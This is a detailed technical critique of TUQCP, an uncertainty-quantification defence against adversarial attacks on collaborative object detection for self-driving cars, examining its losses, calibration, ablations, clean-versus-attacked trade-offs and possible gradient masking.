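The best spread equals the error only when the head can set the spread for each object separately. The head doesn't receive the true position as input, so it has to rely on signs that an error is likely, such as distance or traces of a perturbation. If the head can't distinguish two objects, it gives both the same spread, and the best value is the square root of their average squared error.

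Suppose one car's box is off by 1.0 metre because of an attack, and another car's box, which the attack didn't affect, is off by 0.2 metres. The table shows how strongly different losses correct each box. The TUQCP row assumes equal weights for the regression and uncertainty losses, and a regression loss of half the squared error. The β-NLL row replaces the standard uncertainty loss with a modified one, described below.

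| Loss on the coordinates | Gradient, attacked car | Gradient, unaffected car | Attacked car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Uncertainty loss, head can't tell the cars apart | 1.9 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Uncertainty loss, head can tell them apart | 1.0 | 5.0 | 17% |
| TUQCP's sum, head can tell them apart | 2.0 | 5.2 | 28% |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5, head can tell them apart | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

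When the head can't recognise the attacked car, the uncertainty loss divides the training effort between the two cars exactly as squared error does. When it can, most of the effort goes to the other car, whose box was already nearly right. The two hoped-for benefits of learned uncertainty therefore conflict, because as the head gets better at warning of attacks, a smaller share of training goes into correcting the boxes that attacks damage.

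TUQCP limits this effect by keeping the original regression loss, so in the example the total push on the attacked car rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The attacked car's share of the push across both cars still falls from 83% to 28%, which matters because both cars update the same weights. Every frame in TUQCP's training contains attackers, so the competition is between objects that the attack displaced and objects that it did not.

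Giving attacked objects a smaller share of the training signal may or may not be harmful, depending on which vehicles can see the object. If only the attacker could see a car, its true position can't be recovered from the remaining messages, and training on that error is wasted. If the ego vehicle or an honest partner also sees the car, the detector could learn to rely on them, and weakening that training is a mistake. The uncertainty loss treats these cases alike because it depends only on the size of the error and the predicted spread.

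The main study of this effect, *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022), used ordinary inputs. It trained a small network to fit a sine curve with very little noise. The network reached the best fit in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the uncertainty loss it still hadn't fitted the whole curve after 10 million.

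Seitzer and colleagues traced the failure to a feedback loop. At first the network fits roughly a straight line and predicts a spread that matches its errors. Then it begins to fit one part of the curve, where the predicted spread shrinks and the gradients grow. The rest of the curve keeps its large spread and small gradients. They compared this to sampling the training data unevenly. By the end, the loss weighted points in the badly fitted region as if they were sampled about a hundred times less often than under uniform sampling.

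The neglected points may be the ones that matter most. Seitzer and colleagues studied a network that predicted how an object moves when an agent acts on it. The examples that training had effectively neglected, because the network predicted high uncertainty for them, were those with physical interactions, which were the most important to get right. Kendall and Gal regarded loss attenuation as an advantage because it reduces the influence of outliers. That makes sense when large errors come from noisy data, but in TUQCP's training data only the inputs are corrupted, and the box labels are correct.

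Seitzer and colleagues proposed a remedy, β-NLL, which multiplies the loss by a power of the variance:

$$L_\beta = \lfloor \hat\sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \log\hat\sigma \right)$$

The brackets mark a factor that training treats as a constant when computing gradients. The size of the gradient on the prediction becomes $|e|/\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. With β = 0 this is the ordinary uncertainty loss. With β = 1 the box receives the same gradient as under squared error, while the head still learns a spread. With β = 0.5, all examples whose predicted spread matches their error produce gradients of the same size.

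On the object-movement task, β = 0.5 reduced the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, and on a harder robotic task from 0.00163 to 0.00096. Plain squared error, with no uncertainty output, gave 0.0068 and 0.00103, so most of the improvement came from removing error that the uncertainty loss had added. The effect was much smaller on the task closest to perception, estimating depth from photographs, where the error was 0.385 with the ordinary uncertainty loss, 0.379 with β = 0.5 and 0.378 with squared error. The likelihood of the true depths, which measures how well the predicted distributions fit, also got worse with β = 0.5. Attenuation may therefore reduce an object detector's accuracy much less than the sine curve suggests.

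Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for finding brain lesions, adopts β-NLL with β = 0.5 because the variance estimate otherwise scales the loss on the prediction. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for regression on imbalanced data and calls the effect "optimization laziness". Attacked objects could be affected similarly to rare examples if they are a minority of the objects in each frame.

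A stricter remedy is to let the uncertainty loss train only the variance output, so that it can't change the predictions or the features that both outputs share. *CAAL* (2026), a method for atmospheric data, uses a design of this kind, called Faithful, as one of its baselines. A Faithful head would be a useful control for TUQCP. If the detector's AP under attack stayed the same with this head, the uncertainty loss couldn't have been responsible for any improvement in the boxes. If the AP fell, the loss would have been improving detection, either by reweighting the errors or by adding information to the shared features.

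It is unclear how much attenuation occurs in TUQCP itself. Huang and colleagues report average values of the uncertainty loss in the hundreds on test frames. Errors about 30 times the predicted spread would give a value of 450, so the spreads are far too small on new scenes, at least for some objects. The uncertainty loss would have amplified the pressure on attacked boxes if the spreads were also too small during training, but weakened it if the head had memorised the training errors. Comparing the predicted spreads for displaced and unaffected objects in the training frames would show which happened.

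### What the head does without attacks

TUQCP's uncertainty head and loss come from earlier work on collaborative detection without attacks. Su, Li and colleagues (2022) added a similar head to detectors in their Double-M Quantification method, described in *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*. They trained and tested the detectors on V2X-Sim, and describe their work as the first attempt to estimate the uncertainty of collaborative detection.

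The Double-M head outputs a covariance matrix for each corner of a box. Suppose a car stands diagonally on the map and the detector is unsure how far along the road it is. The errors in the two coordinates of a corner then tend to rise and fall together. A covariance matrix can represent this as a tilted ellipse, while two separate spreads can only give an ellipse aligned with the axes. The uncertainty loss generalises accordingly, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix:

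$$\frac{1}{2}(y-\hat y)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(y-\hat y) + \frac{1}{2}\log|\hat\Sigma|$$

Double-M combines this head with a moving block bootstrap, which repeatedly retrains the detector on resampled data. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the method resamples blocks of consecutive frames rather than single ones. After each round, it records the detector's errors on the validation set. The final covariance for a corner combines three quantities:

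$$\bar\Sigma = \Sigma_e + \frac{1}{2}\Sigma_a + \frac{1}{2}\hat\Sigma$$

$\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of all the recorded validation errors, $\Sigma_a$ is the average covariance that the head predicted on the validation set, and $\hat\Sigma$ is its prediction for the current corner. Only $\hat\Sigma$ changes from one object to the next, so the other two terms set a minimum for the final covariance. In an invented one-dimensional case with $\Sigma_e = 0.10$ and $\Sigma_a = 0.04$, if the head predicts a variance of 0.02 for one car and 0.50 for another, the final variances are 0.13 and 0.37, so a 25-fold difference shrinks to less than threefold. This protects against overconfidence, but it also makes an unusual object stand out less.

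Su, Li and colleagues interpret $\Sigma_e$ as epistemic uncertainty. But the recorded errors also include sensor noise, so the sum seems to count part of the aleatoric uncertainty twice.

Their experiments measure the head's effect on clean AP for a single vehicle, early fusion, and DiscoNet, an intermediate-fusion detector that is also TUQCP's main test case. Each cell gives AP at overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

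| Method | Single vehicle | DiscoNet | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 46.5 / 41.3 | 66.6 / 60.8 | 69.8 / 64.8 |
| Head only | 43.3 / 39.2 | 66.4 / 60.9 | 69.3 / 65.3 |
| Bootstrap only | 46.6 / 40.8 | 67.1 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 64.5 |
| Double-M (both) | 43.8 / 39.7 | 67.2 / 62.7 | 70.4 / 66.4 |

The head alone barely changed the scores of the two collaborative detectors and lowered the single-vehicle detector's score by 3.2 points at the lower threshold. Su, Li and colleagues report Double-M's largest gain as 3.04%, which is relative to DiscoNet's score of 60.8 and amounts to 1.9 points. At the higher threshold, the collaborative detectors scored best with both the head and the bootstrap. There is therefore little evidence that an uncertainty loss by itself produces better boxes on clean inputs.

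TUQCP kept the uncertainty head without the bootstrap. It also replaced the covariance matrix with a separate spread for each coordinate, which Su, Li and colleagues had tested on the early-fusion detector. With the head alone, this version scored 68.5 at the lower threshold, compared with 69.3 for the covariance matrix.

Both changes already appear in MOT-CUP, an object-tracking system built on a collaborative detector and described in *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2023). MOT-CUP uses the simpler spreads partly because tracking algorithms don't describe boxes by their corners. It has the same per-coordinate loss, kind of head and calibration method as TUQCP. TUQCP adds the attack during training.

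### Calibrating the spread

A head trained this way can overfit, in which case its spreads match the errors on the training data and are too small on new data. Split conformal calibration corrects the spreads with a single factor computed on held-out data. For each held-out coordinate, divide the actual error by the predicted spread:

$$s = \frac{|y-\hat y|}{\hat\sigma}$$

A score of 2 means the error was twice the spread. For $n$ scores sorted in increasing order and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the factor $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The interval for a new coordinate is $\hat y \pm \hat q\hat\sigma$.

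Suppose there are nine held-out scores, and the interval should miss the truth at most 20% of the time:

$$0.3,\; 0.5,\; 0.6,\; 0.8,\; 1.0,\; 1.1,\; 1.4,\; 1.9,\; 3.2$$

The position is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8\rceil = 8$, so $\hat q = 1.9$. If the detector predicts the edge of a car at 12.0 metres with a spread of 0.3, the calibrated interval is 12.0 ± 0.57, or 11.43 to 12.57 metres.

The method works because a new score from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine old ones. It therefore has an 80% chance of landing in one of the first eight, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds even if the errors are not Gaussian or the head is poor, though a poor head gets a larger $\hat q$ and wider intervals. However, the new input must come from the same distribution as the held-out data, and an attacker can break this condition.

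TUQCP uses an error rate of 10% and takes its scores from the validation set. Su, Han and colleagues specify that the detector must not have been trained on the calibration data, since otherwise the scores would be too small. Huang and colleagues are less clear about this, because their formula for the training objective includes the validation set while their algorithm loops only over the training set. The algorithm also applies PGD only to training frames, which suggests that they computed $\hat q$ on clean frames.

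Even with properly held-out data, the 90% guarantee assumes independent examples, but V2X-Sim's 1,000 validation frames come from only ten scenes, and consecutive frames are a fifth of a second apart. The guarantee also applies to each coordinate separately. A box seen from above has eight coordinates, two for each corner. If their errors were independent, all eight intervals would contain the true values only 43% of the time. Errors within a box are usually correlated, so the real figure is probably higher, but the method doesn't guarantee that it reaches 90%.

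Calibration also changes what the spread means. Both MOT-CUP and TUQCP multiply the spread by $\hat q$ and use the product as the calibrated uncertainty. For a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation, $\hat q$ would be about 1.64 at 90% coverage. The product is half the width of a 90% interval, so a planner that treats it as a standard deviation would overestimate the uncertainty.

Multiplying every spread for a coordinate by the same factor can't make the head better at distinguishing good boxes from bad ones. If one car's position had twice the spread of another's before calibration, it still does afterwards. Calibration also can't move a box or change its confidence score, so it can't change AP. But Huang and colleagues credit conformal prediction with a 3.9% improvement in detection accuracy under attack. Their algorithm computes $\hat q$ before the weight update, but $\hat q$ doesn't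 appear in the loss, so the improvement may just be variation between two training runs.

### Using uncertainty to weight sensors

At test time, TUQCP reports a spread for each box but does not change the detections. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes UMoE, a system designed for a single vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. UMoE uses the uncertainty to change the result. If one sensor's detections look unreliable, it can reduce their confidence scores before combining them with the other sensor's detections.

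In UMoE, each sensor has its own detector with a variance output, trained with a loss similar to TUQCP's. UMoE also runs each detector's output layers ten times with random units switched off. It combines the variation in the boxes across these runs with the predicted variance to score location uncertainty. It divides this score by the size of the box so that nearby cars don't seem uncertain merely because they look large. UMoE computes a second score by comparing each detection's class uncertainty and confidence with those of correct detections in the validation set.

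The raw scores for the camera and the laser scanner aren't comparable, because their boxes use different coordinates and the two sensors react differently to fog or an attack. UMoE therefore passes each sensor's scores through a separate small network, called an expert. A gating network then combines the experts' outputs and produces new confidence scores.

UMoE's training included no attacks. Lou and colleagues trained the detectors on ordinary driving data, froze them, and then trained the experts and the gating network together with the fusion network. For the attack test, they applied PGD only to camera images from the test split of KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes, and left the laser data unchanged. According to their appendix, the attack took four steps of one pixel level each, which matches the stated strength of 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

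The table gives the AP for cars at a 3D overlap of 0.7, on the dataset's easy, moderate and hard objects. SECOND and PointPillars are both laser detectors.

| System | Clean | Camera attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND, without UMoE | 91.6 / 81.9 / 77.7 | 87.8 / 77.7 / 73.9 |
| SECOND, with UMoE | 90.3 / 81.9 / 79.0 | 89.4 / 77.8 / 75.3 |
| PointPillars, without UMoE | 90.4 / 81.8 / 78.6 | 85.5 / 75.4 / 73.3 |
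| PointPillars, with UMoE | 89.9 / 80.5 / 77.8 | 88.7 / 77.8 / 75.6 |

Under attack, UMoE gained between 0.1 and 3.2 points. On clean inputs, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.3. Adversarial training reduced clean performance far more in the detectors that Chen and colleagues studied, but the attack on UMoE was also far less damaging. Even without UMoE, the systems lost only four to six points, because the laser scanner still worked. In shared perception, by contrast, the attacker's features enter the same fused map as everyone else's.

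Against PGD, the uncertainty scores helped only in combination with the experts and the gating network. When Lou and colleagues fed the SECOND system's scores straight into the fusion network, its AP on easy objects under attack was 85.8, lower than without any uncertainty. But the same simplified system beat the one without uncertainty by 1.6 to 4.0 points on scenes with dense fog or snow from another dataset. They didn't test the experts and the gating network with only the ordinary confidence scores.

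Lou and colleagues also changed more than the uncertainty in this comparison. They retrained the UMoE detectors with dropout and raised the threshold for deleting overlapping boxes from 0.5 to 0.7, which leaves more candidates for the fusion network to choose from. The ten runs also slow the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to 6. TUQCP's head needs only one run, but the detector cannot use it to discount a suspicious message.

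## What do training-only and training-plus-test attacks measure?

TUQCP's uncertainty head doesn't change the detections at test time, so it can only make the boxes more accurate by changing the detector's weights during training. Huang and colleagues trained several versions of DiscoNet and tested them with and without attackers. The size of the benefit depends heavily on which two versions one compares.

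### Four conditions

Attackers can be present during training, at test time, in both or in neither.

| | Clean messages at test | Attacked messages at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No attack: normal clean AP | Test-only attack: AP of an unprepared detector under attack |
| Adversarial training | Training-only attack: clean AP of the defended detector | Training-plus-test attack: AP of the defended detector under attack |

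In a training-only attack, the developer attacks the detector during training as part of the defence. This is different from data poisoning, in which an outsider corrupts the training set. The training-only condition corresponds to driving with the defended detector when all the other vehicles are honest.

Cells in the same row of the table use the same weights and differ only in the messages, so the difference between them is the damage from the attack. The difference between rows shows how much performance the defence loses on clean messages in the left column, and how much it gains under attack in the right column. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one mixes the defence's loss on clean messages with the damage from the attack.

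A small difference along the bottom row doesn't show that a defence works, because a detector that never finds anything has an AP of 0 with and without attackers, and therefore a difference of 0.

### What DiscoNet gained and lost

The test used V2X-Sim's ten test scenes and the same PGD attack as in training (25 steps, a budget of 0.5, two attackers among six agents). Huang and colleagues write that two to five vehicles share data in each scene, so the attackers may have made up most of the ego vehicle's partners in some scenes.

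| Version of DiscoNet | Clean, AP at 0.5 | Attacked, AP at 0.5 | Clean, AP at 0.7 | Attacked, AP at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.84 | 25.27 | 64.43 | 23.56 |
| Uncertainty head | 68.82 | 40.94 | 63.79 | 39.03 |
| Adversarial training | – | – | – | – |
| Head and adversarial training | – | 45.12 | – | 41.23 |
| Full TUQCP (adds calibration) | 54.48 | 47.74 | 46.61 | 42.08 |

At an overlap of 0.5, full TUQCP gained 22.5 points under attack and lost 16.4 points on clean messages. At 0.7, it gained 18.5 and lost 17.8, so the gain and loss were nearly equal. Huang and colleagues include the clean loss in their table, but their discussion of these results compares detectors only under attack.

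Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If attackers are present in a share $p$ of frames, and AP averages roughly in proportion, the undefended detector and full TUQCP do equally well when

$$70.84 - 45.57p = 54.48 - 6.74p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.42$$

The undefended detector has the higher average AP when fewer than 42% of frames contain two malicious vehicles, or fewer than 49% at the stricter overlap threshold. Few people would expect attacks in close to half of all frames. A developer might still prefer TUQCP because a missed car is worse when someone has deliberately hidden it, but average AP doesn't support that choice.

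The version with only the uncertainty head looks much better by this measure. It overtakes the undefended detector once attackers are present in 11% of frames, while full TUQCP does so only at 68%. Adversarial training is hard to justify here if the head's gain under attack is real, but the ranking is not valid if that gain comes from a failure of PGD.

A vehicle can also defend itself by ignoring all messages, but it then gives up a large gain in accuracy. *V2X-Sim* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports that early fusion between vehicles beat a single vehicle by 41.1% at an overlap of 0.5 and 51.6% at 0.7. In attacked frames, however, full TUQCP seems to do little better than a vehicle working alone. It scored 47.7 under attack, while the single-vehicle detector of Su, Li and colleagues scored 46.5 on the same dataset without attackers. This comparison is inexact, because their DiscoNet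 scored about 4 points lower than Huang and colleagues' version. The benefit of collaboration shows mostly in clean frames, where TUQCP's 54.5 is about 8 points higher than the single vehicle's score.

Excluding attackers avoids retraining the detector. Yu and colleagues split the vehicles into two groups in every frame, run the detector on each group and compare the boxes with those from the last trusted frame. Honest detections have a similarity of about 0.8 to the previous frame's, while attacked ones rarely exceed 0.3. With $k$ attackers, a random group contains none of them with probability of roughly $2^{-k}$, so if a quarter of the checks succeed, there are probably two attackers. They treat vehicles whose groups keep failing the check as suspected attackers.

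Yu and colleagues' method restored 79.4–86.9% of pre-attack precision, while full TUQCP kept 67% of the undefended DiscoNet's clean AP. The comparison favours Yu and colleagues because they tested a weaker attack, with a budget of 0.3 and 15 steps. But their method does not change the detector's weights, so it loses clean AP only when it wrongly excludes honest vehicles or checks a group too small to see everything.

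### The 80.41% improvement

Huang and colleagues' main claim is that TUQCP improves detection accuracy by 80.41% under the same attacks. They tested it on six detectors:

| Detector | Attacked, without TUQCP | Attacked, with TUQCP | Gain in points | Relative gain at 0.5 | Relative gain at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 28.23 | 51.65 | 23.4 | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| DiscoNet | 25.27 | 47.74 | 22.5 | 88.9% | 78.6% |
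| When2com | 17.57 | 29.50 | 11.9 | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| CoMamba | 29.32 | 52.51 | 23.2 | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Early fusion | 30.09 | 53.61 | 23.5 | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| Single vehicle | 22.45 | 31.46 | 9.0 | 40.1% | 47.3% |

The first three columns of numbers are for an overlap of 0.5. The ten relative gains of the five collaborative detectors average 80.41%. Including the single-vehicle detector lowers the average to 74.3%. At an overlap of 0.5, the average gain is 20.9 points for the five collaborative detectors and 18.9 points for all six.

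The relative improvement is large partly because the undefended detectors do so badly under attack. An increase from 5 to 9 would also be an 80% improvement. The figure leaves out the loss in clean performance, which Huang and colleagues measured only for DiscoNet. The other four collaborative detectors gained between 12 and 24 points under attack, but the results don't show how much clean performance they lost.

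When2com scored lowest both with and without TUQCP, even though the attack on it had a smaller budget (0.3 instead of 0.5). It may be a weak detector, since *V2X-Sim* found it no better than a single vehicle even on clean data.

A single vehicle receives no messages, so the attack on it must have altered its own data, which is outside TUQCP's threat model because the ego vehicle is honest in that model. The smaller gain here may mean that TUQCP relies partly on honest partners. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of shared perception, reports a similar effect without any uncertainty head, with attacks doing less harm when more agents are honest.

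### The missing row

Huang and colleagues added the components to DiscoNet one at a time. Under attack, the uncertainty head raised AP at 0.5 by 15.7 points, adversarial training by another 4.2 and calibration by another 2.6. They conclude that all the components help, particularly the uncertainty head.

But the gain from each step depends on the order in which the steps were added. Adversarial training came second, so it could only fix errors that the head had left. If it had come first, it might have produced most of the gain and left little for the head. Huang and colleagues didn't test DiscoNet with adversarial training and no head, which would show whether this is the case.

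If $A$ is the missing AP under attack for adversarial training alone, the head contributes $45.12 - A$ points to the combined system. This equals the 15.7 points that the head gained by itself only if $A$ is 29.45, which would mean adversarial training alone improved the undefended detector by just 4.2 points. That seems unlikely, because in Li and colleagues' test on one scene, adversarial training alone raised AP under PGD by 31 points, although their attack took 15 steps instead of 25. If it achieved even two thirds of that gain on DiscoNet, $A$ would be about 46 and the head would add nothing.

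The missing version, adversarial training alone, was an obvious one to test because Tu and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already used it in shared perception. A fair test would also measure its clean AP. If it reached an AP of 43 under attack but kept a clean AP of 62, many developers would prefer it to full TUQCP.

### How much could be chance?

Huang and colleagues report one result per version, with no repeated training runs and no error bars. The 1,000 test frames, like the validation frames, come from only ten scenes. If the difference between two detectors varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 8 points, its average over ten scenes has a standard error of $8/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$ points, before counting variation between training runs.

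The calibration step gives a rough idea of this variation. Rescaling the spreads can't change AP, yet when Huang and colleagues added this step, AP under attack rose by 2.6 points at an overlap of 0.5 and by 0.9 points at 0.7. The 3.9% improvement they credit to calibration is the average of the two relative gains.

If the full system and the version without calibration had the same training procedure, the 2.6-point difference between them is noise. In that case, the 4.2 points from adversarial training can't be clearly distinguished from noise either, but the head's 15.7 points can. However, a single pair of runs gives a poor estimate of the noise. The 2.6 points could also come from a difference in training data. If the full system trained on the ten validation scenes, as the formula for its objective implies, and the version without calibration didn't, the full system had an eighth more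 training data.

The uncertainty scores also suggest that more than the calibration changed. The average uncertainty loss fell from 491 to 467. Rescaling would explain this fall if $\hat q$ were about 1.03, because multiplying every spread by $\hat q$ divides the squared part of the loss by $\hat q^2$. But calibration should have produced a much larger factor, because the predicted spreads are far too small for at least some objects, unless a few enormous errors dominate the average.

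With spreads this small, the score can fall when the intervals widen. If an error is 30 times the spread, doubling the spread cuts the squared part of the loss from 450 to 112.5, so the score improves by hundreds even though the stated uncertainty has doubled and the box has not moved. Huang and colleagues describe such a fall as a reduction in uncertainty and write that lower values mean narrower intervals. But the 38.59% reduction in uncertainty they report from adversarial training could come from wider spreads, smaller errors or both.

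Huang and colleagues' results also show signs of copying errors. They report two uncertainty scores that, by their formulas, should always differ by $\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$, or 0.92. The second score is 0.92 higher in most rows, but it is 2.78 higher for the version with the head and adversarial training, and 0.92 lower for the head alone on clean messages, as if someone had swapped the two numbers. These scores don't affect AP, but the apparent errors are a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points.

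### Was PGD still working?

The head's gain of 15.7 points under attack is hard to explain by chance, but it is surprising because that version of DiscoNet never saw an attacked message in training. Feng and colleagues write that after nearly a decade of research, only adversarial training has produced robustness results that held up at the usual attack strengths. They re-examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist attacks, and the apparent robustness disappeared once they fixed implementation errors. TUQCP's head isn't Bayesian, but its gain fits the same pattern, in which a network given uncertainty estimation without adversarial training does far better under a standard gradient attack and loses almost no clean performance.

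Gradient masking could produce this pattern. Harmful inputs would still exist, but the gradient would fail to guide PGD to them, which can happen in more than one way. An attacker who uses a different search method could find these inputs.

The gradient can vanish because of rounding. If a two-class network scores the right class higher than the wrong one by a margin of $m$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same step in both cases. But once the margin exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is 0 and the attack takes no step.

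A gradient can also be computable but point the wrong way. Suppose an attacker can shift one feature value up or down by as much as 0.5, and the detector reports a car while its score is above 0. The score starts at 1.0. Moving the value up first lowers the score to 0.9, then raises it again. Moving the value down first raises the score to 1.1, but at −0.5 the score is −0.4 and the detector misses the car. PGD follows the initial slope, so it moves the value up and settles where the score is near 0.9, which makes the detector look robust.

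TUQCP's uncertainty loss can produce very large gradients when the predicted spread is small, and these gradients change features that the classification branch also uses. This could make the classification loss more uneven around each message. It could also improve the features, for instance by teaching the detector where its information is reliable. Either effect would raise AP under PGD, but it is an open question whether TUQCP's head has either one.

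Huang and colleagues write that the base detectors and TUQCP faced the same attacks. The comparison is sound if this means the same settings, with new perturbations computed for each detector. But if they computed the perturbations once against plain DiscoNet and reused them, the other versions faced only an attack aimed at a different network, which is usually weaker.

Besides the probable misprint in the sign of the gradient, their printed algorithm uses the detector's own predictions as labels. This is normal when an attacker doesn't know the true boxes, and Li and colleagues also allow it in their attack. But it makes an attack less reliable against a detector that makes many mistakes. If the detector misses a car on clean messages, the attack treats "no car" as the correct answer, and pushing the detector away from that answer may make it detect the car.

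### Attacks on other losses

To test whether TUQCP generalises to other attacks, Huang and colleagues ran PGD on three different losses against the fully trained system:

| Loss that the test attack used | AP at 0.5 | AP at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.48 | 46.61 |
| Classification | 47.74 | 42.08 |
| Box regression | 54.08 | 49.25 |
| Classification and location | 47.74 | 42.08 |

They interpret the similar scores as robustness to different attacks. But the attack on the regression loss did almost no damage at an overlap of 0.5, and at 0.7 the detector scored 2.6 points higher under attack than without it. A competent attacker can always send an unaltered message, so AP under attack shouldn't exceed clean AP except by chance. This suggests the regression attack was not working properly.

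Predicted labels might again be responsible. If the regression attack used the predicted boxes as ground truth and started from the unaltered message, the error would start at zero. With a squared-error loss, the gradient would also be zero, so PGD couldn't take a first step. AP would then equal its clean values, which it nearly does at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The combined attack produced the same AP as the classification attack to two decimals at both thresholds, although the uncertainty loss differed slightly. The classification loss may have dominated the combined loss. In that case, the experiment contains only one effective attack, the one TUQCP trained on.

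All three also use PGD, which may be a weak attack on shared perception in general. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, PGD succeeded in only 9–15% of attempts to make a false box appear at a chosen place, despite using about twice as much computation per frame as the paper's own attack. That attack bases its feature distortion on a physically shifted object position, and it succeeded in 94% of attempts against V2VNet, one of the detectors in TUQCP's main experiment. We can't predict TUQCP's score from these rates, because placing a false box is a different goal from lowering AP, but they show that a detector can look safe under PGD and still be easy to fool with another attack.

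### Checks that could settle it

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Building one against TUQCP's boxes is relatively simple. The head doesn't influence the detections at test time, so an evaluator can delete it and attack the rest as an ordinary detector. The head also has no random component, so the evaluator doesn't need to average gradients over many runs, as they would with a Bayesian network. They only have to test whether a better search does more damage than PGD.

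The most useful subject is the version with the head and no adversarial training, which scored 40.9 under attack.

| Check | Result that would suggest gradient masking |
|---|---|
| Compute perturbations on plain DiscoNet and apply them to the version with the head | They do more damage than PGD run directly on the version with the head |
| Run PGD from many random starting points and keep the most damaging result | AP falls well below 40.9 |
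| Add steps and enlarge the budget without retraining | AP stops falling or rises |
| Search by querying the detector, without gradients | AP falls below the PGD result |
| Maximise a different loss, such as Li and colleagues' full detection loss or the Carlini–Wagner loss | AP falls sharply |
| Add random noise of the same maximum size | The noise does about as much damage as PGD |

Huang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the budget, but they retrained the detector for each setting, so those results can't serve as the third check. Passing a single check would also mean little, as Li and colleagues' results with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack show.

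If the gain remained after all of these, the next control would be a Faithful head without adversarial training. Its boxes should score about the same under attack as plain DiscoNet's, which score 25.3. A much higher score would suggest that training or testing differed in some way other than the uncertainty loss.

For anyone deciding whether to combine the two methods, the missing row matters more than these checks. Even if the head's 15.7 points are entirely real, they don't show that the head improves a detector already trained adversarially. Finding out requires training DiscoNet with adversarial training alone, using several random seeds, and testing it under the same attacks.

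No one appears to have published such a test. The paper's public record lists a single version, from 4 February 2025, and there seems to be no independent replication. *GLST* (2026) has a suitable format, since it compares defences for shared perception using the same detector, communication setting and attack configuration. It uses three attacks, including PGD from a random starting point and a close variant that starts from the unaltered features. The rival defences it tests are ROBOSAC and LUCIA, but not TUQCP.

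## Does predicting evidence instead of variance change the trade-off?

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares adversarial training with and without an uncertainty component in image classifiers, a comparison that is missing for TUQCP. Its method, Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), outputs evidence for each class instead of ordinary class scores. Compared with a nearly identical method without evidence, EV-AT had higher clean accuracy in every reported setting and usually about the same accuracy under attack.

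### Two outputs with the same best guess

An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$ for each class $c$. The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities are then $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$, and their sum $S$ is the total concentration. The mean probability of a class is $\alpha_c / S$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest mean. The larger $S$ is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its mean.

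In an invented example, a classifier has to choose between a car, a lorry and a bus:

| | Little evidence | Much evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3, 1, 1 | 39, 19, 19 |
| Parameters $\alpha$ | 4, 2, 2 | 40, 20, 20 |
| Total $S$ | 8 | 80 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the car's probability | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of the mean probabilities | 1.04 | 1.04 |

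An ordinary classifier outputs only the mean probabilities, so it can't distinguish these two outputs. The Dirichlet can, but whether this helps depends on how the system uses it. Sournac and colleagues define their uncertainty score as the entropy of the mean probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. Because the two outputs have the same mean probabilities, they get the same score.

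The amount of evidence still limits how confident the classifier can be, because no parameter can fall below 1. With three classes, giving the car a probability of 0.9 requires parameters of at least 18, 1 and 1, which means at least 17 units of evidence. An output with almost no evidence therefore has high entropy. A large amount of conflicting evidence also produces high entropy, so high entropy doesn't imply that there is little evidence.

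### How EV-AT trains

EV-AT computes one loss on the clean image and another on how much an attack changes the output. For a clean image with true class $y$, the first loss is

$$L_{\text{EV}} = -\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the mean probabilities. If the object in the example is a car, this loss is 0.69 for both outputs. The second term removes the evidence for the true class and penalises the remaining evidence, which is for wrong classes. This penalty is 0.32 for the output with little evidence and 3.18 for the output with a lot. These values are then multiplied by $\lambda$, which rises to at most 0.1 during training.

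The supplement lists a slightly different first term, the expected negative log-likelihood, which averages the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. It would give 0.76 for the output with little evidence and 0.70 for the output with a lot. The two versions are nearly equal when there is plenty of evidence.

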